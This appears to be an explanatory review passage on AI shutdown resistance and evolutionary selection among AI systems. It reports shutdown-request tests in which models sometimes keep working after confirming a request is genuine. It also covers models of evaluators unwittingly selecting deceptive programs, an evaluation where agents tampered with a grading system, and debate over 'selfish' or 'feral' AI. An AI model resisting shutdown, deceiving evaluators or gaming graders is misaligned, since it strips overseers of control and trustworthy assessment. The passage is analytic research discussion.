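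In the newest large test, *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions. They ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models, which could check whether each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on real conversations with developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

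Models were often much more likely to fail to stop when they couldn't check who had sent the shutdown request. On command-line tasks, the failure rate rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Ignoring an unverified message may be the right response, so these failures aren't clear evidence of a wish to survive. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one.

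Doubts about the sender can't explain every refusal. In the developer conversations, about 61% of failures to comply came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. The models often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, but in many cases they gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues warn that the stated reasons don't establish a model's real motivation.

The timing of refusals also gives some support to the task explanation. On software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of non-compliance rose from 1.6% early in a session to 6.1% near the end, when it had less work left to finish. But on command-line tasks, the overall rate was lowest at the end. Models were also least likely to continue when told that the task had been cancelled. We would expect this if they mainly cared about the task, although that message, unlike most of the others, didn't tell the model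 to terminate.

A more direct test would put finishing a task in conflict with surviving. Researchers could give a model a task that it can complete only by ending its own run, with no penalty for leaving the task unfinished. A model whose main goal is to finish its work should complete the task, while one whose main goal is to survive should leave it undone.

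## What does selection favour among AI systems that copy or design their successors?

Reproduction can shape AI systems even if no agent is rewarded for reproducing. This only requires a process that copies some systems and drops others. Suppose a company runs two customer-service programs, and every month it moves computers from the one that draws more complaints to the other. After a year, nearly all its computers run the program that draws fewer complaints. The company selected for a low complaint rate, although neither program represents complaints or copies of itself. A program trained to get itself copied might have spread less if it annoyed customers.

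### Programs on a tree

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas a program might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs on an infinite tree that branches from one root program towards later designs. No lineage returns to an earlier point on the tree.

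The model uses two sets of numbers. Q(n, m) is the probability that program m, when it designs a successor, designs program n. This depends only on how the program works, so people can't set it directly. The fitness f(m) is the amount of computing resource that people allocate to m's successors. They might base it on how well m does a measurable job, or on their own judgment after talking to it. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the amount of program n in the next generation is

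yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Q(n, m) × f(m) × yₘ(t).

For example, suppose a program has fitness 2 and designs X three-quarters of the time and Y the rest of the time. One unit of that program turns into 1.5 units of X and 0.5 units of Y.

A program's own fitness may be a poor predictor of how its line will do. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but designs only successors of fitness 1, whose successors also have fitness 1. Program B has fitness 2 and copies itself. The tree counts each copy as a new program with the same fitness. The last column of the table is for a version of A that designs an exact copy of its own program 10% of the time. These copies also have fitness 3, but they produce only copies like themselves.

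| Generation | A's line | B's line | A's line with 10% exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 32 | 27 |
| 6 | 3 | 64 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 5,908 |

A's line triples once and then stays at 3, while B's doubles every time and overtakes it in the second generation.

Harris measures this kind of success with the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the total size of a program's line after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

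g = lim Z(s)^(1/s), as s goes to infinity.

For each line, g is the geometric mean, over the generations, of the arithmetic mean fitness of all the line's programs in each generation. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. The logarithm of g is the line's long-run growth rate per generation. A line with a higher long-run growth rate than the rest of the population as a whole eventually makes up almost the whole population.

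The exponent shares some weaknesses with Pence and Ramsey's growth rate. Suppose programs in one line always have fitness 1, while those in another have fitness 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. Both exponents are 1, but the second line shrinks to 1/(t + 1) of its original size after t generations, so its share approaches zero. The limit that defines the exponent may also not exist. And because the equation tracks expected amounts, it omits the risk that a line with only a few running programs dies out by chance.

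A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because its line is part of the ancestor's line. In one of Harris's examples, the root has fitness 1 and each program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The first change in fitness is 1/2, the next is 1/4, and so on. The root's exponent is 2, because fitness approaches 2 along a line in which every change is an improvement. A program made worse by the first change has fitness 0.5 and an exponent of 1, and its line's share of the population shrinks to nothing. Testing only the root would reveal its fitness but not its exponent, which depends on designs that don't exist yet.

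### When does fitness rise?

Harris shows that fitness need not rise. If each program designs exactly one successor, the population has only one path to follow, and fitness along it could fall towards zero. Fisher's theorem does not rule this out, because it leaves out changes between parent and offspring. Harris points out that even an intelligent program might design worse successors, because a temporary drop in fitness might be a necessary step towards later success.

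One way to limit the decline is to require every program to have at least a fixed chance η of designing a successor as fit as itself. The line's average growth factor is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness. This guarantee is weak: with η = 10% and a highest fitness of 3, the floor is only 0.3, and the population's mean fitness can keep rising and falling.

Harris gets a much stronger result from "locked" copies, which have the same fitness as the original and produce only locked copies. If reachable fitness has an upper limit and every program produces a locked copy with probability at least η, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value. The share of programs that fall short of this value by any given margin shrinks to zero.

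The last column of the table shows why. Nine-tenths of A's successors are still poor, but the locked tenth triples every generation, and A's line overtakes B's in the sixth generation. If the chance of a locked successor were only 1 in 1,000, this would happen in the eighteenth. The theorem guarantees the outcome for any fixed chance above zero, but it may take many generations.

The result fails if fitness has no upper limit. In one counterexample, each program in a series is so much fitter than the last that its successors outnumber all earlier programs. Of those successors, 10% are locked copies, 1% are the next program in the series, and 89% are useless programs with a fitness of zero. Mean fitness grows without limit, yet the useless programs make up about 89% of every generation.

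The theorem requires the locked copies to keep receiving resources at the same rate forever. Developers can store an old program exactly, but storing it doesn't guarantee those resources, because customers may lose interest in the program even if it works as well as it ever did.

### Usefulness and deception

People usually care how useful a program is, and its fitness may be an imperfect guide to that. Harris lets usefulness vary at random among programs of the same fitness, with an average μ(f) for those of fitness f. If μ is continuous and bounded, and fitness converges to its highest value f*, the population's expected usefulness converges to μ(f*).

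This may not be the best available outcome. Suppose programs of fitness 1, 2 and 3 have average usefulness of 1, 5 and 4. Fitness and usefulness are positively correlated, but the population ends up at fitness 3, with an average usefulness of 4 instead of 5.

The outcome may be far worse if a single program can cause a catastrophe. If one in a million programs is dangerous, a population of ten million still has ten dangerous programs running. Harris models an extreme case by setting usefulness to ln f, where f is fitness, so any program with zero fitness brings the total to minus infinity, however small its share of the population.

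Harris also models programs that gain resources by deceiving the people who evaluate them. A program's fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deception, and successors inherit the two traits independently. With locked copies and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values. Suppose capability can contribute at most 2 and deception at most 1. The most capable honest program then has fitness 2, and an equally capable program with the maximum contribution from deception has fitness 3. If both copy themselves, the deceiver's line is about 58 times as large after ten generations.

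This result depends on evaluators rewarding deception on average. If they caught it often enough that deceivers lost resources overall, honest programs would have higher fitness, and the same theorem would predict that honesty would prevail. The result also depends on deception and capability varying independently. If better deception always meant less capability, the population would move towards whichever combination of the two had the highest total fitness.

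Harris tentatively suggests allocating resources by automated tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. A recent incident suggests that exploiting tests could also be a serious problem. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents had to capture a "flag" from a target program. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Brennan and colleagues caution that this doesn't show how the agents acquired the behaviour.

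### Copies that succeed or fail together

In Harris's model, a program's fitness never changes. Brennan and colleagues instead study what happens when the environment rewards different actions at different times. In their model, described earlier, copies that choose the rewarded action (completing a task or observing a rule of conduct) leave m copies each, and the others leave none. If the environment rewards the task with probability p, and a share f of the copies chooses it, the line's long-run growth rate is

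ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This rate is highest when f = p. Any other share reduces it by the relative entropy between p and f. Departing from Kelly's rule reduces the growth rate of a gambler's money by the same amount. When p is 80%, choosing the task 70% of the time reduces the rate by about 0.026 per generation, and choosing it 90% of the time reduces it by about 0.044. After a hundred generations, these lines are typically about 8% and 1% as large as a line that chooses the task 80% of the time. A line that always chooses the task lasts five generations on average.

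The best share can differ between situations. If people never reward the task in one kind of situation, such as a request to reveal a secret document, the best share there is zero. The same formula therefore covers both strict rules and trade-offs.

A designer who doesn't know these probabilities could give the agent fixed weights for the value of the task and the importance of the rule. But a valuable enough task will then outweigh any rule. Brennan and colleagues fitted the best fixed weights to a simulated environment with 144 situations, in 60 of which people never rewarded the task. When the rule's importance was 2.5, the fitted agent broke it about 29% of the time if the task was worth 3 and about 78% of the time if the task was worth 4.

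An agent could instead learn from experience. A simple rule is to choose the task with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n), where n is how many times the situation has come up and k is how many times the environment rewarded the task. With enough experience, this probability approaches the best share in every situation. Brennan and colleagues call the process "socialization" when people provide the rewards.

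Later training can undo a learned preference for good conduct. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times and people rewarded good conduct every time. It then enters a test environment that rewards only the task. The agent needs 100 further exposures before it chooses the task half the time, but at least one violation is more likely than not within 12. With 1,000 earlier exposures, these figures rise to 1,000 and 37. Ten times as much earlier experience delays the point at which the agent chooses the task half the time tenfold, but delays the first violation only about threefold, because small chances of a violation add up over many exposures.

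Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the simulated environment. Some learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and others to repeat their own rewarded actions. Some trained only on the newest observation, while others also reviewed their whole history. Only the network that predicted rewards and reviewed its history came close to the best shares. Networks that repeated rewarded actions moved towards always choosing the action that succeeded more often, which is best for a single copy but eventually fatal for the line.

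In the test environment, networks that predicted rewards without reviewing their history broke the rules more than 97% of the time after three or four exposures per situation. The network that reviewed its history broke them 12% of the time after 21 exposures per situation. These experiments test how networks learn and forget, but not the claim about lines of copies, because the networks changed through training rather than through some copies multiplying while others disappeared.

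Brennan and colleagues say that people already select among copies when they train and use AI agents. A training loop can carry forward the instances that earned rewards, and a customer can give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. The model's more specific assumptions are harder to meet in practice. If each customer judged a separate copy independently, always choosing the task would be best. If all copies shared the same result only half the time, choosing it 88% of the time would be best.

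The advantage of matching also depends on the assumption that unsuccessful copies leave nothing behind. If the rewarded action leaves two copies and the other action leaves one instead of none, always choosing the task gives long-run growth of about 74% per generation, against 66% for matching the 80% reward rate. Developers who keep a model's files can start new copies even after every running copy has failed, so the risk of extinction that makes matching worthwhile seems low for most models today. That risk is higher when one violation leads an operator or regulator to withdraw a model permanently.

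### Natural selection or breeding?

These models describe what would follow from particular kinds of selection, but whether AI development as a whole resembles natural selection is disputed. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it does, because AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Developers are likely to build many different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy the successful ones. The copies needn't be exact, because imitating a rival company's design also passes on its features.

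Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. For example, some companies might tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. Agents of the second kind have more options and will generally outperform the first, so the companies that use them will grow and others will copy them, even if nobody wants selfish agents.

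Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. AI systems may change in large, planned leaps. Developers borrow improvements from one another, so lines of descent mix. Above all, engineers can partly foresee the effects of a change and choose systems for the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select animals for docility, so competition among animals or products need not reward aggression, even when it is fierce.

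They agree with Hendrycks about one case. They think natural selection could make superintelligent systems very dangerous if those systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry repeats that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things.

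In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They are more worried about the possibility of ecosystem scenarios. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller warns that evolving AI systems would be particularly hard to control.

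People still decide which systems get most computing resources, as both Harris's model and the comparison with breeding assume. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view of current AI development, but it doesn't make the results safe. A dog breeder can usually tell whether a dog bites, whereas the evaluators in Harris's model can't always tell whether a program is deceiving them, so they breed deceptive programs while trying to breed useful ones. Hendrycks likewise notes that merely appearing useful can help a product spread.

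The tangled lines of descent are a problem for Harris's model as well as for Hendrycks. The model's tree gives every program exactly one parent, which Harris acknowledges rules out merging code or reusing parts of earlier systems. Suppose engineers build a new system by combining program A's code with data produced by program B. The new system could count as a descendant of A, of B or of both, and the lineage exponents of A and B would depend on that choice.
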